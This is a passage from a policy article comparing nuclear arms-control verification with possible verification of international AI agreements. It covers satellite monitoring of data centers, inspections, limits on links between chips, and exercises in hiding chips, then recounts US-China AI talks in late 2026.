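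Some evidence suggests that satellites could detect large violations. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia's suspension, the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But small details can be ambiguous. In one commercial image of open submarine tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective seals. They expect satellites to detect fewer violations at first than a system with inspections would.

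For AI, governments could agree to leave cooling equipment uncovered and not to disguise data centers as other buildings. They could also shut down a declared hall while a satellite passed, so that others could see the fans stop. A state could do this without a treaty, an approach that UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) calls "demonstrative verification". These measures would be cheap, and other states could check them with existing satellites.

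A data center's fans would reveal much less to a satellite than an open missile silo does. Verifying a limit on missiles requires knowing whether a silo contains one, and a sharp enough image can show that. A stopped fan shows only that the hall is idle at that moment. Satellite cooperation would therefore help verify the size and location of data centers, but not compliance with a limit on training.

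### Visits to suspect sites

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit some places that a state has not declared as nuclear facilities. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need similar access rights to find hidden data centers.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states tend not to demand inspections of a suspected violator backed by a great power. They propose a new organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and inspect sites when something looked unusual. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

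This would remove a political obstacle but create more work for inspectors, because false alarms would send them to many innocent sites. Nuclear inspectors already struggle to reach firm conclusions. Baker reports that for 2021 the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force for undeclared nuclear activities.

A delayed inspection could still find hidden chips, because moving thousands of them takes time and leaves behind racks, cables and cooling equipment. It would be much less likely to find forbidden work, because an operator can stop a training run and move the model elsewhere within minutes or hours. Deleted files also leave nothing like the uranium dust that inspectors found in an emptied warehouse in Tehran.

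Morić and Korda argue that nuclear inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of a violation. Refusals are weaker evidence in AI, because companies have valuable secrets to protect even when they are doing nothing illegal.

### Proving a claim without giving away the secret

Nuclear negotiators found ways to let inspectors in without showing them everything. Hosts escorted inspectors, examined their equipment, and put soft covers over warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential safeguards information.

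AI secrets are arguably easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because a copy of the weights is a finished model. A device that can read a chip's memory to check a declaration could also be used to steal the contents.

MIRI's report suggests avoiding this by limiting the connections between chips instead of reading the data. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data center. The group could run a model that answers customers' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. If the slow link carried 12.5 megabytes a second, it would send a million words of answers, about 6 megabytes, in half a second, but would take 44 hours to send the 2 terabytes of corrections from one training step of a trillion-parameter model.

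Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Developers are learning to train models with less communication, which weakens this method. If they compressed the corrections a hundredfold, each exchange would take less than half an hour. Training methods that exchange data only occasionally might then become practical, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit.

Confidential tests of a model's abilities need a different safeguard. Some chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved. A rival could use it to run an agreed test and see the score without seeing the weights. MIRI's report warns that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. For now, negotiators could protect AI secrets reasonably well while inspectors count chips, but not with any certainty while they check what the chips are doing.

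### Practice against hidden sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for exercises in which one team tries to evade monitoring and a second team tries to catch the first. A government could install several thousand chips in ordinary-looking buildings and give the searchers satellite images, customs records and electricity data. The searchers would also examine many innocent sites, so the exercise would measure false alarms too.

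A small exercise would give only a rough answer. If the searchers found all 10 of 10 hidden sites, the government could be 95 percent confident that they would find at least 74 percent of similar sites. If they found all 30 of 30, that minimum would rise to about 90 percent. The result would apply only to the disguises used in the exercise, and a real opponent might invent a better one.

Exercises that test monitoring are easier to hold for AI than for nuclear weapons. A government can legally hide chips it owns, whereas a realistic test of nuclear monitoring might require a secret enrichment plant. A single country could begin the AI exercises at once, because they don't require a rival's cooperation.

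### Speed, private ownership and politics

A treaty on AI could become outdated before it entered into force. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Negotiators could write the aims into the treaty and let a technical body update the thresholds. Baker similarly recommends flexible powers. Such flexibility would help with predictable changes such as more efficient training, but not with a breakthrough that let developers build dangerous AI with a few hundred chips.

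Private companies own most of the leading AI data centers outside China and have made no promises to foreign governments. But governments have put private industry under inspection before. Nuclear-weapon states offered to put their own commercial nuclear plants under safeguards, which eased other countries' fears of a competitive disadvantage. For AI, a government would need domestic laws requiring companies to keep records and admit inspectors. It would also need qualified staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

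The objection about time is harder to answer, because nuclear verification took decades to develop and governments have largely stopped adding to it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

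Progress can be quick when political conditions are right, as it was in the 1990s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a frightening event could create those conditions, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But danger alone has not been enough. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 59, while the treaty banning biological weapons scored 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little. They attribute the strongest systems to political symmetry, where both sides had similar reasons to demand verification and similar abilities to carry it out.

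The United States and China are roughly symmetrical in that each has large AI companies and good satellites. But the United States has more and better chips, so a limit based on the chips each country has today would preserve its lead. China would have reason to object even if inspectors could verify the limit perfectly.

### What governments and companies have begun

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps.

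In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two countries had scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November.

The incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even so, domestic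 reporting rules would give each government records it could use in a later agreement, which fits Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring it from outside would be extremely hard, because no satellite or power meter can show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

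The United States is also extending its chip controls without China's agreement. In November it restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. Before the new rules, the think tank IFP forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Enforcing the rules will require better records of who uses these chips, and those records could later help verify an agreement. But the restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach, because China says they violate the two leaders' understandings.

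In July 2026 an open letter called for tools to pace AI development. Verification would be one of them, because a developer that slows down wants to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders considerable access, but Anthropic chose to admit METR and decided what to redact. A rival government would need access that the company could not withdraw and evidence that the government could check itself.
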